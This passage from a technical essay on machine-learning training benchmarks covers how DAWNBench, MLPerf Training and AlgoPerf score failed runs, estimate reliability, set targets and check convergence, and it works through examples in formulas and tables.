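$$p + (1-p)\,c = \frac{1}{p}, \quad\text{so}\quad c = 1 + \frac{1}{p}.$$

A penalty of ten matches the time restarts take only for an entry that succeeds one time in nine, and a penalty of two is too low for every unreliable entry. This mismatch is less of a fault in a solver competition. A training recipe that misses the target can run again with a new seed, but a solver that gets stuck on a problem may well get stuck again, so its penalty stands for the harm of having no answer.

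The organisers of the 2009 SAT Competition asked how much speed should make up for a failure. They imagined one solver that solves 100 problems in a total of 100 seconds, and another that takes 1,000 seconds on the same problems but also solves a 101st. They thought the choice between them depended on the user. Under today's penalty of 10,000 seconds for an unsolved problem, the slower solver would always win, because its total could not exceed 6,000 seconds and the faster one would score 10,100.

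Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2022), in *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions*, call the choice of penalty multiple arbitrary. They also point out that raising the time limit can lower a program's penalised score. Suppose a program finishes in 10 minutes on 60 percent of its runs and in 12 minutes on the rest. If the limit is 10 minutes and each unfinished run counts as ten times the limit, the program scores 46 minutes. With a 12-minute limit, the same program scores 10.8 minutes.

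One proposal is for organisers to first state how much a result is worth at each moment. A proof from six assumptions about consistent preferences shows that one should give each run a value that falls from 1 for an instant solution to 0 at the deadline, then compare averages. If the value falls in a straight line, the ranking is the same as ranking by mean time with every failure counted as finishing exactly at the deadline. Counting a failure as ten times the time limit $T$ therefore suits a user who has one attempt, a deadline of $10T$, and a result that loses value steadily until then.

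### Time to solution at 99 percent confidence

A quantum annealer is a machine that searches for the lowest-energy arrangement of many two-way switches. A single attempt on the machine that Rønnow, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Defining and detecting quantum speedup*, tested took at least 20 microseconds and often missed the best arrangement. They therefore asked how many attempts a user needs for a 99 percent chance of at least one success. If the attempts are independent, all $R$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^R$. Setting this to 0.01 gives

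$$R = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For $p = 0.6$, $R$ is 5.03, so the time to solution is about $5.0T$. Rønnow and colleagues round up to whole attempts, giving $6T$, because at least one of five attempts succeeds only 98.98 percent of the time. *Demonstration of a scaling advantage for a quantum annealer over simulated annealing* (2017) omits the rounding because the jumps make trends harder to see. It also leaves out the time for programming the machine and reading the results, which took several times as long as the annealing on the hardware used. A training benchmark would similarly have to decide whether to count loading data and compiling code, which a restart may have to repeat. The 99 percent convention is still in use, for example in *Performance of quantum annealing for 2-SAT problems with multiple satisfying assignments* (2025).

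The gap between $1.67T$ and $5.0T$ is the extra run time needed to guard against bad luck. Most users of the example entry would finish after one or two runs, but 6.4 percent would need more than three. Both figures are total run time, not how long the user waits. Somebody with five free machines could start five runs at once and have a 99 percent chance of success after $T$, using $5T$ of machine time.

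### When a slower, reliable entry wins

Suppose a rival entry always reaches the target. If one lucky run decides the ranking, as in DAWNBench, the rival wins only if it is faster than $T$. With restarts, it wins at anything below $1.67T$. A tenfold penalty raises the limit to $4.6T$, and requiring 99 percent confidence raises it to about $5.0T$. If the unreliable entry takes 10 minutes, a reliable 16-minute entry beats it on expected time with restarts, and a reliable 45-minute entry beats it under the last two rules. Few people who could restart after a failure would choose the 45-minute entry. Those two rules make more sense for somebody with a deadline.

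Competitors can respond by changing the length of their runs. *Speeding up Quantum Annealing with Engineered Dephasing* treats the length of an attempt as something to optimise, with options ranging from one long, reliable attempt to many short, unreliable ones. The same applies to training. Here is an invented recipe at three lengths, with the time limit equal to the length of the run.

| | 10 minutes, 60% attainment | 12 minutes, 90% attainment | 15 minutes, 99% attainment |
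|---|---|---|---|
| One successful run | 10.0 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
| Expected time with restarts | 16.7 | 13.3 | 15.2 |
| Tenfold penalty | 46.0 | 22.8 | 16.4 |
| 99% confidence, without rounding | 50.3 | 24.0 | 15.0 |

A competitor would submit the 10-minute version if one success is enough, the 12-minute version if the score is expected time, and the 15-minute version under either of the other two rules. The penalty for a failed run therefore influences how reliable the submitted entries are.

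### What five runs can show

All of these formulas depend on $p$, which a benchmark has to estimate from a few runs. The usual exact method is the Clopper–Pearson interval (1934). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes it as the set of attainment rates that a two-sided test would not reject, given the observed successes. For $x$ successes in $n$ runs, the lower limit of a 95 percent interval is the rate at which $x$ or more successes would occur 2.5 percent of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which $x$ or fewer would occur 2.5 percent of the time.

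For five successes in five runs, the lower limit solves $p^5 = 0.025$, which gives 48 percent. For other counts, *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives the limits as quantiles of the beta distribution, which most statistics software can calculate. The last two columns below show the results of the two cost formulas at both ends of each interval.

| Result | 95% interval for the attainment rate | Expected time with restarts | Time at 99% confidence |
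|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% | 1.06T to 6.8T | 1.6T to 29T |
| 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% | 1.00T to 2.1T | 1.0T to 7.1T |

The upper row covers almost the whole range from a good entry to a nearly useless one. Five successes in five runs are compatible with an entry that fails half the time. An entry would need 17 successes in a row to put the lower limit on its success rate at 80 percent, and 36 to put it at 90 percent. Hansen and colleagues warn that even 4 successes in 15 runs do not differ significantly from none in 15 at the 5 percent level, although the estimated runtimes can look very different.

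These intervals are somewhat wider than necessary. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) weighs the extra width against the guarantee that the interval contains the true rate at least 95 percent of the time. The common shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives narrower intervals but fails badly for five successes in five, where the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100 to 100 percent.

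### Which entries each rule favours

With so few runs, the score depends heavily on how the benchmark combines them. The table below shows how often an entry would get a finite time from five runs if the benchmark counts each miss as an infinite time, as AlgoPerf does.

| Rule | True attainment 60% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Median of five | 68% | 94% | almost 100% |
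| Trimmed mean, without the fastest and slowest | 34% | 74% | 98% |
| At least four of five must succeed | 34% | 74% | 98% |
| Plain mean | 8% | 33% | 77% |

A plain mean of times favours consistent entries, but nearly a quarter of the time it would reject an entry that reaches the target in 95 percent of runs. A finite penalty softens this, though one miss with a tenfold penalty still outweighs any plausible gain in speed. The median favours entries that are fast slightly more than half the time. *ParamILS* reports this effect from early experiments, in which tuning for the median runtime produced solver settings that timed out on a large share of problems, though fewer than half. Tuning for the mean gave good overall performance and fairly competitive medians.

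With the trimmed mean, an entry can miss the target in one run out of five and still receive a score, which is the average of the middle three run times. This suits entries with an occasional bad run but gives little protection to a user who gets that run. Requiring four runs in five to reach the target allows the same number of misses, but gives no credit for raising the success rate from 80 to 100 percent. It favours the fastest entry that can just meet the requirement. A built-in retry helps an entry do so, and raised the example entry's success rate from 60 to 84 percent. Luck also helps, especially for a competitor who can test many candidates before submitting one.

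Modded-NanoGPT applies the target to the mean final score. This rule uses the size of each score, so it gets more information from the same runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 points, the mean of five has a standard error of about 0.07 points, while the attainment rate from those five runs may be uncertain by tens of percentage points. The rule favours entries whose scores cluster just above the target. An entry with its mean exactly on the target misses in about half its runs. This is harmless if the misses are measurement noise, but if they are real, it doubles the expected time to reach the target.

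Rare collapses count much more heavily against an entry when it is judged by its mean score than when failed runs are restarted. An entry that normally averages 94.4 percent but drops to 50 percent in one run out of a hundred has a long-run mean of 93.96 percent, so it fails a target of 94. With restarts, those collapses would add only about 1 percent to its expected time. However, 95 percent of five-run tests would contain no collapse and so would miss the problem.

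## How MLPerf Training tightened its rules, 2018 to 2026

MLPerf Training has had rules on the choice of model and the number of runs since its first round, v0.5, in 2018, whereas DAWNBench accepted a single run of almost any model. MLPerf is meant to compare computer systems, so the organisers try to hold the training method constant while the hardware and software vary. Otherwise, a chip could look faster only because its maker found a better learning rate.

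David Kanter, the executive director of MLCommons, said in a 2021 talk that time to train is expensive to measure and varies a lot between runs. He still prefers it to throughput as the "least bad choice" (Kanter, 2021, *Challenges and Directions in ML System Performance*).

### When the clock starts and stops

Mattson and colleagues explain that the clock starts when a system first touches any training or validation data and stops when the network reaches the target on the validation set. Reading the data and checking the accuracy therefore both count towards the time.

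The measured time excludes starting up the cluster, because that depends on local administration and on how busy the machines are. It also excludes converting the raw data to another file format, since people usually do this once and then train on the result many times. The rules forbid moving any processing that belongs to training into the conversion stage. Otherwise, an entrant could crop every image in many different ways beforehand and save the results.

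MLPerf also excludes up to 20 minutes of model creation from the measured time, because some software compiles a network into an optimised program before training begins. Compilation takes a negligible share of the time on an industrial dataset, but MLPerf uses public datasets that are usually much smaller, and a large cluster can finish some of the tasks in minutes. Without the exclusion, compilation could have made up much of the result. The 20-minute cap discourages compilation methods too slow for practical use.

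A run's measured time also depends on how often the model is evaluated, because a run only counts as reaching the target at a check. MLCommons' *Contributing*, a guide for people who write MLPerf's reference code, explains how the organisers chose the interval for GPT-3, a large language model that needed about 580,000 training examples to reach its target. Fourteen evenly spaced checks would take up about 5 percent of the run, but a run that narrowly missed the target at one check would have to process another 41,000 examples, or 7 percent of the total, before the next. The organisers settled on a check every 24,576 examples, which raised the time spent on checks to about 8 percent and cut the extra training after a near miss to 4 percent. Checking Stable Diffusion, an image generator, took so long that the organisers moved it outside the timed part of the run. Entrants save copies of the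 weights during training and test them afterwards.

### How many runs, and what happens to failures

The organisers chose the original numbers of runs by studying how much the reference programs varied. With five runs, 90 percent of results from the same system on vision tasks should fall within 5 percent. The other tasks vary more, so they use ten runs, which should bring 90 percent of results within 10 percent.

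The number of runs now depends on the task. Dell's *MLPerf Training introduction*, which covers v3.0, lists 40 runs for a medical imaging task, which has a very small dataset and a lot of variation, and three for GPT-3, where each run is very expensive. MLPerf drops the fastest and slowest runs, so the result for the largest models is the median of three.

According to *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (Nado, Shallue and colleagues, 2021), MLPerf at the time required only four of five ResNet-50 runs to succeed. MLPerf normally dropped the slowest run, and a single failed run was dropped in its place. The rules set no explicit limit on how many sets of five an entrant could try.

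MLPerf also addresses unreliable entries by choosing targets that the reference program reaches every time. Under the guide, people who propose a task train the program with roughly 10 to 100 different seeds, and every run must reach the target.

### Choosing the targets and raising them

Mattson and colleagues set the targets near the best known quality for each model. Lower targets would have shortened the runs, but they might have allowed shortcuts that harm accuracy later, and times would have varied more. In five runs of the ResNet-50 reference program, accuracy varied much more in the first 30 epochs than later. Some targets are still slightly below published results, so that runs reach them consistently in different software.

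A target can also be too close to the best possible score. Learning curves rise steeply at first, bend, and then flatten out. If a score has random noise of size $\sigma_Q$ and is rising by $s$ per epoch, the epoch at which it crosses the target varies by roughly

$$\sigma_E \approx \frac{\sigma_Q}{s}.$$

With noise of 0.1 points, the time to reach the target is uncertain by about one epoch where the curve rises by 0.1 points per epoch. Further along, where the curve rises by only 0.01 points per epoch, the uncertainty is about ten epochs. The guide therefore recommends a target just past the bend, a compromise with its other advice to stay as close as possible to the state of the art.

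The organisers raised three targets after the first round.

| Task | v0.5 | v0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, image classification | 74.9% accuracy | 75.9% accuracy |
| SSD, object detection | 21.2 mAP | 23 mAP |
| GNMT, translation | 21.8 BLEU | 24 BLEU |

Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a network finds and labels objects, and BLEU measures the overlap between a machine translation and a human one. The targets for Mask R-CNN and Transformer stayed the same. One extra percentage point of accuracy for ResNet-50 means 500 more correct answers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

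Training still got faster between the rounds, which were six months apart and used the same underlying hardware. The fastest entries with 16 chips improved by an average factor of 1.3, and the number of chips in the fastest entry overall grew by an average factor of 5.5. Mattson and colleagues attribute these gains partly to better software and partly to rule changes, including permission to use the LARS optimiser for large batches of images.

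Later increases were smaller. BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, had a target of 71.2 percent accuracy in Kanter's list for v1.0 and 72 percent in Dell's for v3.0. The ResNet-50 target stayed at 75.9 percent through v4.1, the last round for which the official results page lists the task.

### What entrants may change

MLPerf has two divisions. In the open division, entrants must use the same dataset and quality measure as everyone else but may change the model and the training method. In the closed division, which is for direct comparisons between systems, entrants may rewrite the reference program for their own hardware if the new version is mathematically equivalent.

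Equivalence is hard to guarantee even for a standard method. Momentum is a common technique that adds a fraction $\alpha$ of the previous update to each new one. If $g$ is the direction computed from the current batch, $\eta$ the learning rate, $w$ the weights and $m$ the accumulated momentum, one software library, Caffe, computes

$$m \leftarrow \alpha m + \eta g, \qquad w \leftarrow w - m,$$

while PyTorch and TensorFlow compute

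$$m \leftarrow \alpha m + g, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta m.$$

The two versions of momentum give the same weights as long as the learning rate stays constant. If the learning rate drops to a tenth, the second version immediately cuts the accumulated momentum's effect to a tenth, but in the first version the old, larger updates take several steps to fade. Mattson and colleagues found that the difference is often tiny but can make it harder to train with large batches.

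Entrants need some freedom, because a system with thousands of chips needs a larger batch than one with eight, and a larger batch usually needs a different learning rate. MLPerf publishes a list of the hyperparameters that entrants may change on each task, sometimes with the permitted values. For Transformer in v0.5, they could choose between two versions of the Adam optimiser and adjust the learning rate and the warm-up, the period at the start when the learning rate rises. Entrants may also store numbers at lower precision. Dell lists formats from 64 bits down to 4 bits that need no special approval. According to Kanter, entrants cannot change the number of layers or the random ordering of the data, among other things.

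A company with spare machines can still search the permitted settings more thoroughly than a small one. To reduce this advantage, MLPerf lets entrants borrow hyperparameters. While entrants review each other's entries after the deadline, any of them may adopt a competitor's hyperparameters and resubmit, with no other changes to hardware or software. Several entries improved this way in the first two rounds. The settings usually worked between systems of similar size, even when the chips, software and number formats differed, which suggests that much of the advantage they gave did not come from the system under test.

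Borrowing reduces the advantage of a large search but does not stop entrants from tuning to the target. If anything, it spreads very finely tuned recipes to more entries.

Entries also carry a label showing whether customers can get the hardware. "Available" systems can be bought or rented, "preview" systems must become available soon, and "research" systems need not become available. DAWNBench had ranked Google's half TPU Pod on the same leaderboard as ordinary rented machines.

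### Did LARS beat the standard optimisers?

LARS rescales the ordinary momentum update separately for each layer of the network. Its designers hoped this would allow larger batches without extra epochs. MLPerf made it one of two permitted optimisers for ResNet-50, and entries that used it won the next two rounds. One trained for 72 epochs with batches of 32,768 images, and the other for 88 epochs with batches of 65,536. Engineers later cut the 72 epochs to 64. LARS became the usual choice for the task, but nobody had published a serious attempt to match its results with a standard optimiser.

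Nado and colleagues made that attempt with Nesterov momentum, a 1983 variant of momentum. They kept the model and data processing that MLPerf required, set the batch size to 32,768 and allowed 2,512 steps, matching the 64-epoch record. They then tuned the hyperparameters over a series of searches and trained each final recipe 50 times. Configuration A came from this tuning, and configuration B keeps as many of the LARS settings as possible. The last column below gives the chance that at least four out of five runs succeed, calculated from the success rates in the previous column.

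| Optimiser | Median accuracy | Runs that reached 75.9% | Chance of a valid set of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARS | 75.97% | 35 of 50 | 53% |
| Nesterov momentum, configuration A | 75.97% | 34 of 50 | 49% |
| Nesterov momentum, configuration B | 75.92% | 29 of 50 | 30% |

Nesterov momentum matched LARS, so LARS's rescaling was not necessary for the record at this batch size, although Nado and colleagues did not test the larger batch of 65,536. They do not claim that either optimiser is better, since more tuning would probably improve both. They also copied several tricks from the LARS team's published code, including exempting certain weights from the usual penalty on large values, which was essential for both optimisers.

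The table also shows that the record recipe's median accuracy was only 0.07 points above the target, or 35 images out of 50,000, and that 30 percent of its runs fell short. An entrant could expect about half of all sets of five runs to be valid, so three attempts gave about a 90 percent chance of at least one valid set.

Small details of the learning-rate schedule decided whether a recipe passed. LARS reached its median of 75.97 percent with a warm-up in which the learning rate rose in a straight line. When Nado and colleagues replaced the line with a curve that started slowly, and retuned nothing else, the median fell to 75.69 percent. Nesterov momentum did better with the curve, reaching 75.92 percent against 75.79 with the straight line. Anyone who tested both optimisers with the same schedule would have seen one pass and the other fail, and which one passed would have depended on the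 schedule.

With more time, these details mattered much less. Nado and colleagues gave several optimisers 6,000 steps and a simple schedule with little tuning. Nesterov momentum, LARS and Adam all passed 75.9 percent, with medians from 76.2 to 76.9. LAMB, a version of Adam with the same layer-by-layer rescaling, reached only 27.3 percent when it updated all the weights, but 76.3 percent when Adam updated the biases and a few other special weights.

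LAMB's reputation rested mainly on BERT. Its designers had claimed that Adam could not match it at batch sizes above 16,384. Nado and colleagues got slightly better results with Adam than the published LAMB results at much larger batch sizes. At 32,768, for example, Adam's F1 score was 91.58 and LAMB's was 91.48. Adam had done worse in the earlier comparison partly because that comparison used a version of Adam without a standard correction for the first steps, and a learning-rate schedule with an accidental jump. Nado and colleagues did not test MLPerf's own BERT task, which starts from a partly trained network.

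The ResNet-50 results suggest that entrants can greatly affect how fast a network converges by tuning settings that the rules let them change. Dell, by contrast, says that entrants can raise throughput with a bigger batch but cannot easily manipulate convergence. MLPerf's ResNet-50 records were good evidence about whole systems but poor evidence about optimisers, because entrants had little reason to try other optimisers and could not enter most of them in the closed division.

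### Reference convergence points

By 2021, according to Kanter, MLPerf had standardised a direct check on convergence. For each task, the organisers publish reference convergence points, which record how much training the reference program needs to reach the target at several batch sizes. An entry in the closed division may process its data as fast as it can, but it should not need much less data than the reference program did.

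The people responsible for a task make the records by running the reference program. The guide calls for at least three batch sizes and, for each, at least twice as many seeds as an entrant must submit. The runs must use 16-bit or 32-bit numbers to keep errors from very low precision out of the baseline. The score is also checked more often than in entrants' runs. Some of the v5.1 records for two of Meta's language models appear below, with the number of steps calculated from the batch size.

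| Model | Batch size | Mean sequences to target | Steps | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1,152 | 313,344 | 272 | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,304 | 368,640 | 160 | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4,608 | 488,448 | 106 | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 161,587 | 10,099 | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 226,714 | 3,542 | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 345,907 | 2,702 | 7% |

A sequence is one training example, a long stretch of text. The number in each model's name is its size, so the larger model has 405 billion weights. Training with larger batches takes more data in total, as in the MLPerf v0.5 entries, so an entry has to be compared with a record for the same batch size.

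The comparison is a statistical test. The GitHub user psyhtest, in *Llama3.1-8B converges faster than the RCPs*, posted the output for an entry with a batch size of 32. The reference program had run 20 times and needed 215,040 sequences on average, with a standard deviation of 11,977. The checker set a floor of 206,333, but the entry had needed only 180,576, so it failed. The floor in the output matches a one-sided t-test at the 5 percent level:

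$$\text{floor} = \bar{x} - t\,s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_r} + \frac{1}{n_e}}.$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reference runs, and $t$ is 1.711. The counts $n_r = 18$ and $n_e = 8$ are the reference and entry runs left after dropping the fastest and slowest from the original 20 and 10. An entry that converges at the same speed as the reference program should land below the floor about one time in twenty. This entry used 16 percent less data than the reference, a gap of nearly seven standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance.

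The floor also limits how much an entrant can gain by submitting only its luckiest set of runs, to about 4 percent in this example. The limit would be looser for the biggest models. If the same formula applies to Llama 3.1 405B, with one of three runs and four of six reference runs remaining, the floor at a batch size of 1,152 would be about 10 percent below the mean.

When a batch size has no record, the simplest way to estimate its expected value is to draw a straight line between the records on either side. This works well for Llama 3.1 405B, where a line between the smallest and largest batches predicts 371,712 sequences at a batch size of 2,304, within 1 percent of the measured value. For Llama 3.1 8B, a line between batch sizes of 16 and 128 predicts about 240,600 sequences at 64, which is 6 percent too high. A floor 4 percent below that prediction would reject an entry that converged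 exactly as fast as the reference program. Records at more batch sizes reduce this error.

Linear interpolation also casts doubt on the record that the Llama 3.1 8B entry failed to match. Interpolating between the v5.1 records for batch sizes of 16 and 64 gives about 183,300 sequences at 32, which is far below the recorded 215,040 and only about 1.5 percent above what the entry needed. The reference settings for 32 were probably worse than those for the neighbouring sizes, so the entry may just have been tuned properly.

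The two remedies that psyhtest proposed were to slow the entry down, by lengthening its warm-up and adjusting its learning rate, or to have NVIDIA submit new reference points. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, the official results page, describes another. If an entry converges in fewer epochs than the reference program with the same hyperparameters, the organisers normalise its result to the expected number. For a measured time $T$, an entry's data requirement $E$ and an expected requirement $E_{\text{ref}}$, that gives

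$$T_{\text{adjusted}} = T \times \frac{E_{\text{ref}}}{E}.$$

If the Llama 3.1 8B entry had taken 10 minutes, its adjusted time would have been 11.9 minutes. The entry still benefits from processing each sequence quickly, but no longer from needing fewer sequences.

For a hardware buyer, this is mostly the right result. Anyone can use a better warm-up on another company's chips, so a comparison of chips should exclude its benefit. The test also catches mistakes and hidden changes to the training method that reviewers might miss in the code. It removes much of the reason to spend weeks tuning a recipe until it barely reaches the target.

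But the test does not distinguish a lucky or over-tuned recipe from a method that learns more from the same data, so both fall below the floor and lose their advantage. A real improvement can still enter the closed division if the organisers change the reference program or permit a new optimiser, as they did with LARS in v0.6. Until then it belongs in the open division, where entries are harder to compare. The test also depends on how well the reference is tuned. If the reference settings are poor, entrants have to train with more data than they need or wait for new reference records.

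Entrants also still have an incentive to stop at a threshold. If the organisers normalise only entries below the floor, an entry just above it in the Llama 3.1 8B example keeps the whole 4 percent gain, which it would lose by falling just below. An entrant's best recipe is then one that converges slightly above the floor, much as DAWNBench's best recipes finished slightly above 94 percent.

### MLPerf v6.0 and the length of a real training run

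The suite now consists largely of language models. The table below takes its targets from the MLCommons results page, which covers rounds up to v5.0, and its run counts from the v5.1 convergence records.

| Model and task | Target | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, predicting text | Log perplexity of 5.6 | 3 |
| Llama 2 70B with LoRA, summarising reports | Cross-entropy loss of 0.925 | 10 |
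| BERT-large, filling in missing words | 72% accuracy | 10 |
| DLRM-DCNv2, recommendation | AUC of 0.8032 | 10 |
| R-GAT, classifying items in a network of links | 72% accuracy | 10 |
| RetinaNet, object detection | 34.0% mAP | 5 |

LoRA adapts a finished model by training a small number of added weights. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. The v5.1 records also cover Llama 3.1 8B and the image generator FLUX.1, with ten runs each.

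AMD's instructions for reproducing its v6.0 results give the Llama 2 target as a ROUGE-2 score of 0.925, which is probably the cross-entropy loss from the official page, mislabelled. ROUGE-2 measures how many pairs of neighbouring words a summary shares with a human one, so a higher score is better, unlike with loss. A ROUGE-2 score of 0.925 would mean the model reproduced the human summaries almost word for word.

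In v6.0, published in June 2026, the fastest result for Llama 3.1 405B was 7.07 minutes. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* credits it to Microsoft Azure, using 8,192 GPUs. The cloud company CoreWeave used the same number of GPUs to train DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, to its target in 2.02 minutes. The two runs used about 965 and 276 GPU-hours, respectively. If the 20-minute allowance for creating the model still applies, the untimed preparation for the DeepSeek-V3 run could have lasted almost ten times as long as the training.

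Seven minutes is too short to finish training a model of this size, and the target log perplexity of 5.6 is far from the state of the art. Log perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A value of 5.6 corresponds to choosing between $e^{5.6} \approx 270$ equally likely tokens. The earlier GPT-3 task had a target of 2.69, or about 15 tokens, though the comparison is rough because the two models divide text into tokens differently. The guide permits this kind of compromise. Reference runs should take about a week on one GPU, but organisers can lower a target that would take too long, and the largest models are rare exceptions to the time limit.

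The smaller Llama task allows a more exact estimate. AMD wrote in its notes on its v5.1 entry that the task covers an early part of training, when the loss drops quickly and then begins to level off. AMD also lists the validation set as 1,024 sequences, or about 8.4 million tokens, so each sequence has about 8,200 tokens. At the batch sizes in the records, reaching the target therefore takes between 1.3 and 2.8 billion tokens. Meta trained the released Llama 3.1 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, so the benchmark covers at most about 0.02% of the full run.

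A short run is usually enough to measure how fast a system performs each step, since the steps change little during a run. It is weaker evidence about choices whose effects build up slowly. Low-precision numbers that are harmless in the first 3,000 steps could still cause problems later, which was one of the original arguments for high targets. Hardware failures are also rare in seven minutes. NVIDIA notes that commercial training runs can last weeks or months, and over that time a cluster's speed depends partly on how quickly it recovers from failures.

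## AlgoPerf and scoring across many targets, 2023 to 2026

MLPerf is designed to hold the training method constant so that it can compare hardware. AlgoPerf, which an MLCommons working group introduced in 2023, instead fixes the models, the data and the type of machine, and lets only the training algorithm change. Each algorithm must train several different networks, so the organisers have to decide how much a missed target on one workload should count against fast times on the others.

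An entry consists of a few functions that plug into the organisers' code. The first version had four, which updated the weights, set up anything the algorithm needed to track (such as a learning-rate schedule), chose the examples in each batch, and gave a batch size for each workload. The batch size is the only setting that an entrant may choose separately for each workload. As an example of what the rules forbid, Dahl and colleagues describe code that recognises a workload from the shapes of its weights and looks up the best settings for it. A jury rules on borderline cases. The organisers run every entry themselves with new seeds, so entrants cannot pick out a lucky run to submit, as they could in DAWNBench.

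### One algorithm for many workloads

A comparison on a single workload can easily mislead, because the winner can depend on one detail of the model or the learning-rate schedule. Dahl and colleagues trained a standard CIFAR-10 network with two optimisers and got a test error of 3.8 percent with Nesterov momentum and 4.1 percent with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. When they changed how far the filters in the last part of the network move at each step across the image, Nesterov's error rose to 7.3 percent, while AdamW's rose only to 4.2 percent. Adding a short learning-rate warm-up brought Nesterov's error back to 3.8 percent.

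The first version of AlgoPerf had eight workloads: two image classifiers, two speech recognisers, a translation model, and one model each for predicting clicks on adverts, reconstructing MRI scans and predicting the properties of molecules. Hyperparameters that suit one workload rarely suit them all. Dahl and colleagues tried 100 settings for each of four optimisers on all eight workloads. Every setting did at least 16.9 percent worse on at least one workload than the best setting for that workload.

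Results depend heavily on how much tuning an entrant may do, so AlgoPerf runs two separate contests. In one, called external tuning, the entrant supplies a list or range of settings. The organisers train with five of them and count only the fastest run, which imitates a user with five machines. They run this procedure, called a study, five times with different seeds, and the score for the workload is the median of the five study times. Dahl and colleagues had planned 20 settings per study, but the organisers cut the number to five to save computing time.

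Under self-tuning, each study has a single run, and any time spent searching for good settings counts toward the measured time. In the first competition, one self-tuning entry tried three settings one after another. On a speech workload, it needed 1.45 times the external-tuning time budget, while a baseline with one fixed setting needed 0.65 times that budget.

A run that does not reach the target within the budget gets an infinite time. The organisers take the median time of an entry's five studies, so the entry gets a finite time for a workload if at least three studies succeed.

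### How the organisers set the targets

To set the targets, Dahl and colleagues trained each workload with four standard optimisers and 200 settings of each, for three-quarters of the time that external-tuning entries would later get. They took the optimiser and settings from the run with the best validation score, repeated the training with 20 seeds, and made the median result the target. Using the median prevents one lucky run from setting the target, but it also means that only half of the 20 runs reached it. Competitors had more time but could try far fewer settings.

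On ResNet-50, the best recipe used Heavy Ball, which is ordinary momentum. Its best run had an error of 22.53 percent, and the target was 22.57. The best runs with the other three optimisers missed it, with errors of 22.66 percent for Nesterov, 22.70 for NadamW (AdamW with Nesterov momentum) and 23.03 for AdamW. Most competitors later built their entries on Adam or its variants, so they faced a target that 200 settings of AdamW and 200 of NadamW had not reached in the shorter time. When Dahl and colleagues entered Heavy Ball as a baseline with only 20 settings per study, drawn from a range, even it reached the ResNet target too rarely to get a finite median.

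AlgoPerf's original design included a second target on a separate test set. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers dropped this second target before the first competition because it complicated the evaluation. An AlgoPerf time therefore shows only that a network reached the target on the validation set.

To discourage overfitting to the known workloads, the organisers prepared three variants of each, such as one with a different activation function (the simple curve that a network applies to its intermediate values). After the entries were final, they drew one variant at random for each of the six datasets. An entry's times on these held-out workloads do not add to its score. But if it misses the target on a variant, or takes more than four times as long as the fastest entry on that variant, it gets no credit for its time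 on the original workload.

### Performance profiles

Adding up times across workloads would let the longest ones dominate, since the largest time budget in the first version was ten times the smallest. AlgoPerf instead compares each entry's time with the fastest time on the same workload. If entry $s$ takes time $t_{s,w}$ on workload $w$, its performance ratio is

$$r_{s,w} = \frac{t_{s,w}}{\min_{s'} t_{s',w}}.$$

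The fastest entry has a ratio of 1, and one that takes twice as long has a ratio of 2. The performance profile $\rho_s(\tau)$ is the fraction of workloads on which the ratio of entry $s$ is at most $\tau$. The benchmark score is the area under this curve from 1 to 4, divided by 3 so that a perfect entry scores 1:

$$B_s = \frac{1}{3}\int_1^4 \rho_s(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

Here are three invented entries on four workloads, with times in hours and ratios in brackets.

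| Workload | Entry A | Entry B | Entry C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (1.00) | 3 (1.50) | 4 (2.00) |
| 2 | 4 (1.00) | 5 (1.25) | 8 (2.00) |
| 3 | missed | 6 (1.50) | 4 (1.00) |
| 4 | missed | 12 (1.50) | 8 (1.00) |
| Benchmark score | 0.500 | 0.854 | 0.833 |

A is the fastest on two workloads and misses the target on the other two, so its profile stays at one half and its score is 0.5. B's profile is zero until $\tau = 1.25$, one quarter until $\tau = 1.5$, and 1 after that. The area under it is $0.25 \times 0.25 + 2.5 \times 1 = 2.5625$, and dividing by 3 gives 0.854. C's profile is one half until $\tau = 2$ and 1 after that, which gives $(0.5 + 2)/3 = 0.833$. B scores highest although it is not the fastest on any workload.

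The same scores can be calculated more simply by averaging an entry's contributions across workloads. Each workload contributes $(4 - r)/3$, where $r$ is the entry's time divided by the fastest time, or zero if the entry missed the target or $r$ is greater than 4. A miss therefore lowers an entry's score no more than a time four times the fastest would, even though it is formally treated as an infinite time.

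Dahl and colleagues note that profiles change when entries join or leave. In the invented example, removing A, which is in last place, would change the winner from B to C. B would become the fastest on the first two workloads and its score would rise to 0.917, but C's would rise more, to 0.922.

### The first competition

Kasimbeg and colleagues report about 4,000 training runs, which took 49,000 hours on machines with eight V100 GPUs. They count 18 entries, although their tables list 15 and two baselines. This table shows some of the external-tuning results. "Finite times" excludes times that an entry lost because of a held-out variant.

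| Entry | Rank | Benchmark score | Finite times, out of 8 | Average speed-up over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed Shampoo | 1 | 0.78 | 7 | 28% |
| Schedule-Free AdamW | 2 | 0.71 | 6 | 27% |
| Generalized Adam | 3 | 0.64 | 6 | 11% |
| Baseline (NadamW) | 6 | 0.57 | 6 | 0% |
| CASPR Adaptive | 8 | 0.47 | 4 | 24% |

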